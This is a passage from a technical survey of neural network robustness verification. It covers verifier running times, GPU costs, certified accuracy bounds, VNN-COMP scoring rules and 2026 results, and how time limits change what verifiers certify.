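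A few images can change the mean time substantially. On MNIST ConvBig, MN-BaB with an older branching rule certified 78.3% of the images and averaged 21 seconds per image, compared with 77.2% and 46 seconds for the version in the table. The difference in certified accuracy is eleven images out of 1,000. Eleven extra timeouts at 2,000 seconds each add 22 seconds to the mean, which is nearly the whole difference in time, so the means don't show that the new rule made the verifier half as fast on a typical image.

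### GPU-hours on an H100

Kaulen and colleagues published total GPU time for three verifiers in 2025. Each run used one NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU and 28 CPU cores. The limit was 600 seconds of elapsed time per instance, so an instance that runs to the limit uses one sixth of a GPU-hour. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), reprints the measurements and gives the same limit.

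In the table, "solved" covers both proofs and counterexamples. A dash means the verifier did not support the network. The last column is 600 seconds times the number of instances α,β-CROWN left unsolved, as a share of its total time.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN: solved, GPU-hours | VeriNet: solved, GPU-hours | Oval: solved, GPU-hours | α,β-CROWN's time on unsolved instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
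| MNIST 5×100 | 960 | 868, 31.4 | 580, 66.7 | 430, 90.8 | 49% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 947 | 767, 41.3 | 501, 76.6 | 387, 94.7 | 73% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 929 | 918, 1.5 | 868, 11.3 | 842, 15.3 | see below |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 980 | 979, 1.3 | 931, 12.0 | 958, 6.1 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet 2B | 703 | 619, 15.2 | 576, 22.7 | – | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 Marabou | 500 | 193, 51.7 | 176, 54.3 | 187, 53.3 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 Oval21 | 500 | 210, 50.5 | 158, 58.5 | 201, 52.5 | 96% |
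| CIFAR-10 ViT | 500 | 251, 41.9 | – | – | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 SRI ResNet A | 500 | 198, 51.7 | 133, 62.0 | – | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361, 24.7 | 279, 40.3 | – | 94% |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 421, 14.6 | 356, 29.5 | – | 90% |

Over all eleven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN used 326 GPU-hours and left 23% of the instances unsolved. Those instances took about 89% of the time.

The ConvBig row does not fit the calculation, because eleven unsolved instances at 600 seconds each would take 1.83 GPU-hours, and the whole run took only 1.50. Some of the eleven must have ended before the limit, as happens when a verifier runs out of memory. α,β-CROWN solved all but one of the other instances within ten seconds, and the average over all 929 instances was under six seconds.

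The average on Marabou was 372 seconds, but almost no instance took close to that long to solve. According to Kaulen and colleagues, in most cases the verifiers either solved an instance very quickly or did not solve it, and they solved only 11 to 15 instances after the first ten seconds. Some of the solved instances may also have ended in counterexamples rather than proofs, because Zhang and colleagues described the Marabou set in the 2021 competition as mostly adversarial examples.

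Even solved instances were slow on the two fully connected MNIST networks, 5×100 and 8×100. On 5×100, α,β-CROWN took an average of about 67 seconds per solved instance. It again began with a MILP solver, which could run for up to 40% of the time limit, or 240 seconds. Because that maximum grows with the time limit, a longer limit can also increase the time spent on instances that the verifier solves.

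Differences between verifiers also come largely from timeouts. On ConvBig, VeriNet used 9.8 more GPU-hours than α,β-CROWN. It left 50 more instances unsolved, which accounts for 8.3 of those hours at 600 seconds per instance. VeriNet also does much of its work on CPU cores, so its GPU-hours measure how long a GPU was reserved for it, including any time the GPU was idle.

The first five rows, from Kaulen and colleagues, cover every correctly classified image among the first 1,000 in the test set. The last six follow the competition's selection rules, several of which remove easy instances. The ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, for example, exclude any instance that an attack or a quick bound can resolve. Multiplying the average times for these sets by the size of a test set would therefore overestimate the time needed to certify it.

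### Why network size is a poor guide

Neuron count was a poor predictor of difficulty for the two networks Liao and colleagues compared, and averages from Tjeng and colleagues help explain why. The first four networks below classify digits at a radius of 0.1, and the last classifies CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. "Rivals ruled out" is the number of classes the verifier could eliminate using only the initial ranges.

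| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Unstable neurons | Rivals ruled out | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| Residual, certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

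The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took 39 times as long to verify as the other because they were trained differently. Certified training pushes neurons towards staying always on or always off for all allowed changes to the image, which leaves the verifier fewer neurons to split.

The number of unstable neurons predicts verification time better than network size does, but not reliably. The one-layer network has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the large convolutional network but took almost seven times as long. The initial ranges ruled out none of its nine rival classes, so the solver had to handle them all. The residual network has by far the most unstable neurons in the table but was one of the fastest to verify.

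In later measurements, too, verifiers sometimes did better on larger networks. MN-BaB averaged 371 seconds on a residual CIFAR-10 network with 11,364 neurons and certified 23% of the images. On CIFAR-10 ConvBig, which has more than five times as many neurons, it averaged 37 seconds and certified 51.5%, even though the perturbation radius was twice as large. In tests by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 84% of the TinyImageNet instances, which use a medium-sized residual network with 200 classes, but 39% of the Marabou instances, which use a small CIFAR-10 network and have only one rival class to rule out.

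Difficulty can change even when the network stays the same. The Base, Wide and Deep networks also appear in a later benchmark, oval21, whose organisers searched for a radius at which neither an attack nor an incomplete verifier could decide the image. Each oval21 instance covers all nine rival classes. GCP-CROWN averaged about four seconds on the oval20 instances and decided all 300. On 30 oval21 instances, with a limit of 720 seconds, it averaged 145 seconds and left four undecided. Those 30 instances contain 270 comparisons with a rival class, and all but 39 needed only bound propagation.

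König writes that nobody knows what makes some instances harder than others, so it is impossible to tell in advance whether a verifier will finish within its limit. Kaulen and colleagues trained a model to predict timeouts while α,β-CROWN was running, and the number of unstable neurons contributed little to its predictions. They suspect this is because 600 seconds is too short for the verifier to explore the whole tree of splits. The best predictors came from the search itself, particularly the number of subproblems and the current lower bound on the margin.

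## What does it take to certify all 10,000 test images, and what do the undecided ones hide?

Many of the timings so far come from samples of 100 to 1,000 images. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues published the results in their 2026 competition report, because Kaulen drew 60 competition instances from them.

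All six networks were trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method that minimises a weighted sum of the error on images altered by an attack and an upper bound on the worst-case error, computed with interval arithmetic. The networks share a seven-layer design called CNN-7. The wide version has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer.

| Setting | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Hours spent on timeouts |
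|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 183 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 398 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 37 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 66 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 111 |
| All six | | | | 2,994 | 832 |

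The verifier timed out on 5% of the 60,000 instances, with rates from 1.3% to 14.3% for individual networks. These rates understate how hard TinyImageNet is, because the networks misclassify almost 60% of its images, and those need no verification. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rates were 2.3% for both networks at 8/255, 5.7% and 9.6% for the TinyImageNet networks, and 7.9% and 16.8% for the networks at 2/255.

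The training settings probably explain much of this pattern. In their 2026 comparison of training methods, Kaulen and colleagues list the settings of several of their best MTL-IBP networks. The interval bound had a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255, but only 0.001 or 0.002 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. With so little weight on the bound, training does less to make proofs easy, and more images need branch and bound. The wide networks had about twice as many timeouts as the standard ones at the two smaller radii, but almost the same number at 8/255.

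### Hours and money

Each timeout takes 1,000 seconds, so the 2,994 timeouts alone took about 832 hours. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for 398 of those hours, nearly half. Ladner and colleagues do not state the hardware or how long the verifier spent on the images it decided. In the comparison of training methods, each verification run used one H100 GPU, 14 CPU cores and 220 gigabytes of memory. If Kaulen's survey also used one GPU per run, the timeouts took about 832 GPU-hours, or about 35 days on one GPU.

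The verifier also decided about 33,700 correctly classified images, and every second of average time on them adds 9.4 hours to this. If they took ten seconds each, about as long as the solved instances on the Marabou benchmark, the whole survey took around 925 hours, 90% of it on timeouts.

If a cloud provider charges $3 per hour for one such GPU with its share of processors and memory, the timeouts cost about $2,500 and the whole survey about $2,800. At $2 an hour the timeouts would cost about $1,660, and at $5 about $4,160. At the $3 rate, each image that times out costs 83 cents, while an image that the verifier decides in ten seconds costs less than one cent.

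### Comparing many networks

Comparing training methods multiplies the GPU time, because the verifier must run over the test set separately for each network. A proof depends on the network's weights, so the verifier cannot reuse it after retraining.

Kaulen and colleagues compared four methods. IBP trains on bounds from interval arithmetic alone, and CROWN-IBP adds tighter linear bounds. SABR computes interval bounds over a small region around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP is the method described above. Each method can trade some ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so the researchers verified a range of networks per method. The table shows the results for the standard CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

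| Training method | Networks verified | Mean seconds per image | Hours per network | Total hours | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 11 | 7 | 21 | 226 | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 10 | 27 | 75 | 752 | 60.94% |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 47 | 131 | 1,315 | 64.61% |
| SABR | 11 | 52 | 145 | 1,590 | 64.49% |

The two methods with the highest certified accuracy also produced the networks that took longest to verify. The standard network at 2/255 in Kaulen's survey has higher ordinary and certified accuracy than any of the ten earlier MTL-IBP networks in the table. However, its timeouts alone add 66 seconds to the mean time per image, while the ten earlier networks averaged 47 seconds in total. Kaulen therefore calls complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress in certified training.

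Verifying these 42 networks took 3,883 hours. The search that produced them, which trained 1,200 networks and tested each with incomplete verifiers, took 877 hours. On TinyImageNet, training took longer than verification because the dataset is larger and the researchers verified only 23 networks.

Verification across all the datasets, radii and network designs in the study took about 12,800 hours, even though some runs had a limit of only 300 seconds. That is almost a year and a half on one GPU, or about $38,000 at the assumed price. The total times and the averages per image imply that the researchers verified around 300 networks. *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) contains the 145 in the final selection, which excludes any network that another from the same method beats on both ordinary and certified accuracy. The researchers could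 identify the rest as inferior only after verifying them.

The researchers had already avoided most of the possible computing time. Their search tried 300 training settings per method, and running a complete verifier on all 300 MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 would have taken about 39,000 hours. Instead, they ranked the networks by how many images an incomplete verifier could certify, and ran the complete verifier only on the best candidates. Where several had nearly identical results, they verified one of them.

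This shortcut worked least well where complete verification takes longest. For the IBP networks at 8/255, the incomplete and complete verifiers ranked the candidates identically, a rank correlation of 1. For the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33. That figure is imprecise with so few networks, but it suggests the search may have discarded some networks that a complete verifier would have ranked highly.

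Mao and colleagues observe that papers on certified training often quote older results to save the GPU time of repeating the evaluations, even when the verifier and the time limit were different.

### The range of possible robust accuracy

The 2,994 undecided images are all correctly classified, so adding them to the certified images gives the upper bound on robust accuracy.

| Setting | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
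|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% to 36.83% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% to 30.17% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the survey results do not show which network is more robust. The standard network's interval lies entirely inside the wide network's, so the wide network could be up to 12.3 points less robust or up to 8.6 points more robust. For comparison, Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference of more than 0.5 points between training methods as significant.

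If the same share of undecided images were robust on both networks, the wide one would be ahead whenever that share was above 74%. Among the correctly classified images that the verifier decided, about 85% were robust on each network. If each network's undecided images were robust at that same network's rate, the wide one would be slightly ahead, at 72.4% to 71.7%.

That estimate is weak because the undecided images are not a random sample. They have all survived an attack, which removes many non-robust images and suggests that the true share is higher than 85%. But the verifier also removes many images by proving them robust within seconds, so non-robust images may be more common among those left.

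The other two comparisons are also unsettled, but in each the evidence favors one network more clearly. At 8/255, the wide network could be more robust only if at least 90 of its 132 undecided images were robust, and it would need more than 90 if any of the standard network's undecided images were robust too. If the same share of undecided images were robust for both networks, the standard network would be ahead, whatever that share was. On TinyImageNet, the wide network has both the higher certified accuracy and the higher upper bound. The standard network could overtake it only if its 236 undecided images included at least 55 more robust ones than the wide network's 401.

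### Narrowing the intervals

A stronger attack can only lower the upper end of an interval, by 0.01 percentage points for each new counterexample. It usually takes far less computation than a proof, so it is a sensible first step.

A longer run can move either end, because it may produce proofs or counterexamples. Raising the limit to 10,000 seconds for all 2,994 undecided images would take up to 7,485 more hours, even if the verifier could resume each search where it stopped. At $3 an hour, this would cost about $22,500, roughly eight times the estimated cost of the original survey. Nobody can say beforehand how many images the longer run would settle.

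A better verifier might settle some of the images in less time. On one network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, even an incomplete verifier certified some images that a complete one left undecided. Different settings for the same verifier could also help. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration, and Kaulen and colleagues note that careful tuning is crucial to getting strong results from it.

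The number of new results needed to show which network is more robust differs greatly between the three pairs. At 8/255, the upper bound for the wide network is 43 images above the certified accuracy of the standard one, so any mix of 44 new proofs for the standard network and counterexamples for the wide one would show that the standard network is more robust on this test set. On TinyImageNet, 183 proofs for the wide network or counterexamples for the standard one would show that the wide network is more robust. At 2/255, it would take 858 results to show that the standard network is more robust, or 1,235 to show that the wide one is.

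Even exact figures would compare two particular networks, not wide and standard designs in general. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. The certified accuracies at 8/255 differ by only 0.89 points, so chance in training could account for much of the gap. Three networks of each kind would give a fairer comparison, but if they were as hard to verify as the first six, the timeouts alone would take about 2,500 hours.

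## How does VNN-COMP turn time limits into scores?

VNN-COMP tests many verifiers on thousands of instances, so its time limits are mostly much shorter than the 1,000 seconds common in certified training. In 2026, the competition's main part, the regular track, had 3,373 instances with an average limit of 141 seconds.

### The 2026 rules

A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it also chooses the time limit for each instance. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, the limits for one benchmark may add up to at most six hours. The organisers pay for the machines, so the cap also limits their spending. A tool that timed out on every instance would use its machine for 132 hours on the regular track alone. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) put the price of such machines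 at about three dollars an hour, so that run would cost about $400.

VNN-COMP offers three equally priced cloud machines: one with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU, one with an A10G GPU and 32 cores, and one with an older V100 GPU and 8 cores. The tool receives the time limit along with the network and the property, so it can plan how to divide its time. The adjustment for start-up time matters most when limits are short. Start-up took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds in 2026, so without the adjustment the slowest tool to start would lose more than half of a 20-second limit.

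A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the highest points of any tool).

A negative total becomes zero. Every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size, so one more solved instance can add 5.6 points to a tool's score on a benchmark with 18 instances but only 0.09 on one with 1,080. A score of 100 means no other tool did better, even if many instances timed out.

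The penalty discourages tools from guessing when time is running out. A guess that is right with probability p scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs, sometimes reports that a property holds without a proof. On a benchmark of image generators, it gave 19 right answers and two wrong ones, scoring −110 points. Even α,β-CROWN lost first place on one benchmark because of a single error. It solved 59 of 60 instances but scored 440 points, while a tool that solved 53 without an error scored 530.

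The organisers can detect a false claim of robustness only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties held and scored 100. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points it lost across the regular track. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received no penalty, but this doesn't show that its proofs are valid. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with adversarial examples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

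### The speed bonus and its end

In 2021 and 2022, fast tools earned extra points. Under the 2021 rules, the fastest tool on each solved instance earned two points and the second fastest earned one (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). Times under one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal. A tool lost 100 points for a wrong answer. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the organisers settled contradictory answers in 2021 by majority vote. From 2022, a tool that claimed a counterexample had to produce it.

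Loading a software library and acquiring a GPU could take about five seconds, far longer than some of the proofs. This start-up time affected the bonus, so the organisers subtracted it from the measured times.

The bonus could outweigh several solved instances. Suppose two tools compete on 100 instances. One solves 95 and is faster on all of them, while the other solves all 100. The faster tool wins by 1,140 points to 1,105 with the bonus, but would lose by 1,000 to 950 without it.

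The organisers dropped the bonus in 2023 (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). They left it out again in 2024 (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024) and have not brought it back since.

An answer after one second now scores the same as an answer just before the limit. Developers can start with a long attack, or spend minutes tightening the ranges of neurons before the first split, without losing points, as long as the tool finishes in time. Under the old rules, a slow opening stage could lose them the speed bonus on every easy instance. Speed still matters on hard instances, where it may turn a timeout into an answer.

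In 2021, VNN-COMP also gave only one point for a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack could find. Since 2022, every valid counterexample has earned ten points.

### How the six-hour cap shapes the benchmarks

Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so a proposer who wants more instances has to shorten their time limits. The table shows eight benchmarks from 2026. The limits for the last three are averages calculated from the total.

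| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Sum of limits | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h | 1,080 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 30 s | 1.5 h | 152 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h | 160 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h | 186 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h | 36 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 360 s | 6.0 h | 38 |
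| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 600 s | 11.5 h | 68 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 900 s | 15.0 h | 60 |

The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu comes from the six-hour cap, because 186 instances at 116 seconds each take just under six hours. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN usually needed about two seconds or less. safeNLP's 1,080 properties were selected at random to fit the cap. In another benchmark, with networks of increasing size, the time limit determines how many networks fit.

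The last two benchmarks in the table exceed the cap. The extra time made little difference to the ranking on LinearizeNN, where nine tools solved all 60 instances.

The six-hour cap is too short for a full test set with useful time limits per image. For 10,000 images, it allows about 2.2 seconds each. The competition's image benchmarks are therefore small samples, and their proposers rarely draw them purely at random.

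### Why the share solved is not certified accuracy

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances on both CIFAR-100 and the traffic-sign benchmark. On CIFAR-100, it proved 127 properties and found 33 counterexamples. On traffic signs, all 36 of its answers were counterexamples, so it did not certify a single image. The competition counts both kinds of answer as solved.

Proposers also leave out many images that a quick bound or an attack can settle. In the 2026 CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the instances have known adversarial examples and are kept to catch unsound tools. One of the vision transformers misclassifies about 40% of the unaltered test images.

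Removing quickly proved images makes the share of proofs lower than on the full test set, while removing misclassified images and those with counterexamples makes it higher. Converting the share solved into a certified accuracy therefore requires knowing how many images the proposers removed for each reason.

### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 3,164 of 3,373 instances solved, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, or 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines bound propagation, MILP and branch and bound on a GPU. The next two tools, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, solved 2,679 and 2,637.

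α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Of the 209 instances it did not solve correctly, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks: the vision transformers, CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training.

Many of the solved instances do not need branch and bound. Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which runs an attack, tries linear bounds with and without optimised slopes, and then stops. On a machine without a GPU, it solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. More than half of these were in safeNLP, which contains almost a third of the track's instances. Excluding safeNLP, SuperSimple solved 32% and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

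Easy counterexamples account for much of SuperSimple's total. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

### Sixty instances chosen by running time

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark comes from Kaulen's survey of six certified networks. He sorted each network's images into four groups by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in the survey, then drew ten images per network, two from each of the two fastest groups and three from each of the two slowest. The last column below assumes that the published instance numbers follow this order. The results fit that assumption closely, but Ladner and colleagues do not state it.

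| Time in the survey | Instances in the benchmark | Solved by α,β-CROWN in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 12 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 12 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 18 | 12 |
| Timed out at 1,000 s | 18 | 2 |
| All | 60 | 38 |

Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the survey, so the 63% that α,β-CROWN solved is weak evidence of its success rate on a whole test set.

At the running times in the survey, the verifier would have solved only 24 instances within 100 seconds. It solved 38 in the competition, so even without the assumption about numbering, at least 14 of those had taken longer or timed out in the survey. The longer limits clearly helped, as several proofs took between three and nine minutes. Better settings may have helped too, because at least two instances that apparently took over 100 seconds in the survey took only about 69 seconds in the competition.

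Six instances that α,β-CROWN had apparently decided in the survey timed out in the competition. The competition's shorter time limits are one likely reason. They averaged 360 seconds, although at least one was longer than 530, since NeuralSAT solved an instance after 531 seconds. A slower GPU could be another reason, because α,β-CROWN ran on an A10G in the competition.

α,β-CROWN solved two of the 18 former timeouts, finding counterexamples after 12 and 29 seconds. Vibecheck found a counterexample for another in about four seconds, and no tool proved any of the 18 robust. If the numbering assumption is right, some of the images left undecided in the survey are not robust, and a different attack can show this within seconds. Three cases are too few to estimate how many such images there are, especially as Kaulen took the same number of timeouts from each network regardless of how many it had.

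Vibecheck solved 33 of the 60 instances, NeuralSAT 20, PyRAT 16 and SuperSimple 11. All of SuperSimple's answers were counterexamples. The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, also found 11 counterexamples each, but α,β-CROWN produced 27 proofs and Vibecheck 22. This comparison somewhat favours α,β-CROWN, because Kaulen used its running times to choose the instances. α,β-CROWN had already decided 42 of the 60 in the survey, while an image that was easy for Vibecheck but slow for α,β-CROWN could be chosen only from the slower groups.

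### Reading a cactus plot

A tool's score reflects only what it solved within the time limit. To show how quickly each tool solved its instances, Ladner and colleagues publish a cactus plot for each benchmark. These plots usually have one curve per tool, with its solved instances sorted from fastest to slowest, the number solved on the horizontal axis and running time on the vertical axis. A tool whose curve extends further to the right solved more instances, and a tool with a lower curve was faster.

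A horizontal line at 60 seconds crosses each curve at the number of instances that the tool solved within 60 seconds. For Challenging Certified Training, the published running times give these points for four of the tools:

| Tool | Within 10 s | Within 60 s | Within 100 s | Within the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 16 | 22 | 28 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
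| SuperSimple | 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The curves for PyRAT and NeuralSAT cross. PyRAT is ahead at 10 seconds and leads by one instance at 60, but it solves no more instances after 90 seconds, while NeuralSAT solves three more after 100. With a one-minute limit, PyRAT would have ranked above NeuralSAT on this benchmark. Vibecheck's curve climbs steeply at the end because its last five solutions took about two to six minutes each.

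Each curve has its own order, so the tenth point may represent a different instance for each tool. The plot also combines proofs with counterexamples and leaves out unsolved instances. It only approximates how a tool would do under a shorter limit, because a tool given its limit in advance may divide its time differently when it has less.

### Do short limits reward the wrong tools?

Liao and colleagues argued in 2025 that the competition's instances had been fairly easy for five years: tools can solve them within tens of seconds, and the time limit is typically 300 seconds. In their view, developers have therefore optimised their verifiers for such instances and neglected harder ones, including networks not trained to be easy to verify.

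The 2026 results partly support this. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's proofs typically took between 2 and 30 seconds, well within the 100-second limit. The selection process may also favour familiar problems, because a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The criticism fits Challenging Certified Training much less well, since α,β-CROWN left 22 instances unsolved there, and at least 14 of those it solved had previously been slow or undecided.

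Some proposers want short limits. The CORA team, from the Technical University of Munich, chose 30 seconds to encourage fast verification, arguing that spending days on a single instance is often hard to justify. Advanced methods gained little over SuperSimple on the resulting benchmark. SuperSimple solved 147 of the 180 instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152.

Other proposers have tried to make the problems harder. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The new instances get three times the original time limit. In 2026 these instances separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. Kaulen's benchmark was more difficult because he included instances that the leading verifier had failed to decide. He also intended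 SuperSimple to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of 150 instances in a malware benchmark, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish good verifiers from basic ones.

Tuning makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. Müller and colleagues report that in 2022 the MN-BaB team selected its verification methods by hand for each benchmark. An evaluator with a new network would have to repeat that work or accept weaker results. However, a tool can rank high without tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs none, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists it second of seven tools. It fell to fourth in 2026.

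For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning and a fixed set of scored benchmarks to measure progress from year to year. They also propose a batch-processing mode, which could make the competition more like a test-set evaluation.

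## How far does certified accuracy move when the time limit changes?

In the most direct test so far, raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased certified accuracy by zero to eight percentage points, depending on the network. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on seven networks with three different limits, using a machine with a 32-core processor and two RTX 4090 graphics cards. They tested each network on the first 100 test images, so each image accounts for one percentage point.

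### Seven networks at three limits

Five of the networks are fully connected digit classifiers, named after their number of layers and neurons per layer. CNN-B-Adv is the larger of the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks described earlier. ResNet is the CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons that was trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the share of images certified at each limit, with the mean running time per image in brackets.

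| Network | Radius | 10 s limit | 30 s limit | 2,000 s limit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5×100 | 0.026 | 33% (6.9 s) | 35% (18.9 s) | 40% (1,026 s) | 90% |
| Digits 5×200 | 0.015 | 46% (6.5 s) | 49% (16.6 s) | 50% (930 s) | 96% |
| Digits 8×100 | 0.026 | 23% (7.2 s) | 28% (20.1 s) | 28% (1,163 s) | 86% |
| Digits 8×200 | 0.015 | 35% (6.8 s) | 36% (18.2 s) | 37% (1,083 s) | 91% |
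| Digits 6×500 | 0.035 | 41% (6.4 s) | 43% (16.4 s) | 44% (1,003 s) | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 34% (4.3 s) | 40% (8.7 s) | 42% (373 s) | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 25% (2 s) | 25% (2 s) | 25% (2 s) | 25% |

On ResNet, the verifier decided every image within the shortest time limit, so more time could not change the result. On the other six networks together, it left 307 of 600 images undecided at 10 seconds. Raising the limit to 30 seconds produced 19 more proofs. Raising it again to 2,000 seconds produced only ten more and left 278 images undecided.

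Liao and colleagues give two different mean times for 8×100 with the 2,000-second limit, 930 and 1,163 seconds. The table uses 1,163, because the 58 timeouts alone would bring the mean to 1,160. The 930 figure is also the mean for 5×200, so it is probably a copying error.

The mean for CNN-B-Adv is slightly too low for a different reason. If the searches on all twenty undecided images had run for 2,000 seconds, the mean would be at least 400 seconds, so at least two of them must have ended before the limit. They may have run out of memory, which a longer limit would not fix.

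On the small digit classifiers, the verifier's settings mattered more than the time limit. Liao and colleagues report that on 5×100, β-CROWN left 13% of the images undecided and took a mean of 92 seconds per image when it began with a MILP solver. The version in the table left 50% undecided and took a mean of 1,026 seconds. α,β-CROWN also began with a MILP solver in the H100 tests described earlier, which probably explains why it solved about 90% of the 5×100 instances there.

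### The price of one more certified image

The mean times show how much computing each additional proof takes. If a longer limit raises the mean time per image from m₁ to m₂ and the certified share from c₁ to c₂, then

time per extra certified image = (m₂ − m₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

On CNN-B-Adv, raising the time limit from 10 to 30 seconds takes about 73 seconds for each extra image certified ((8.7 − 4.3)/0.06). Raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds takes about 18,200 seconds, or about five hours, for each extra image ((373 − 8.7)/0.02).

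| Network | Extra images, 10 to 30 s | Time for each | Extra images, 30 to 2,000 s | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5×100 | 2 | 10 minutes | 5 | 5.6 hours |
| Digits 5×200 | 3 | 6 minutes | 1 | 25 hours |
| Digits 8×100 | 5 | 4 minutes | 0 | 32 hours spent, no proofs |
| Digits 8×200 | 1 | 19 minutes | 1 | 30 hours |
| Digits 6×500 | 2 | 8 minutes | 1 | 27 hours |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 6 | 1.2 minutes | 2 | 5.1 hours |
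| All six | 19 | 5 minutes | 10 | 15 hours |

No single proof can take longer than 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The price is so much higher because the verifier also has to spend the extra time on all the images that it fails to decide. If a share u of the images is undecided at the limit T₁, and a share g is newly certified by the limit T₂, the price is at most

(u/g) × (T₂ − T₁).

On CNN-B-Adv, the verifier had left 22 images undecided at 30 seconds and certified two of them by 2,000 seconds. It therefore worked on 11 images for each new proof, running for up to 1,970 more seconds on each image. On 5×200, it worked on 47 images to obtain one proof.

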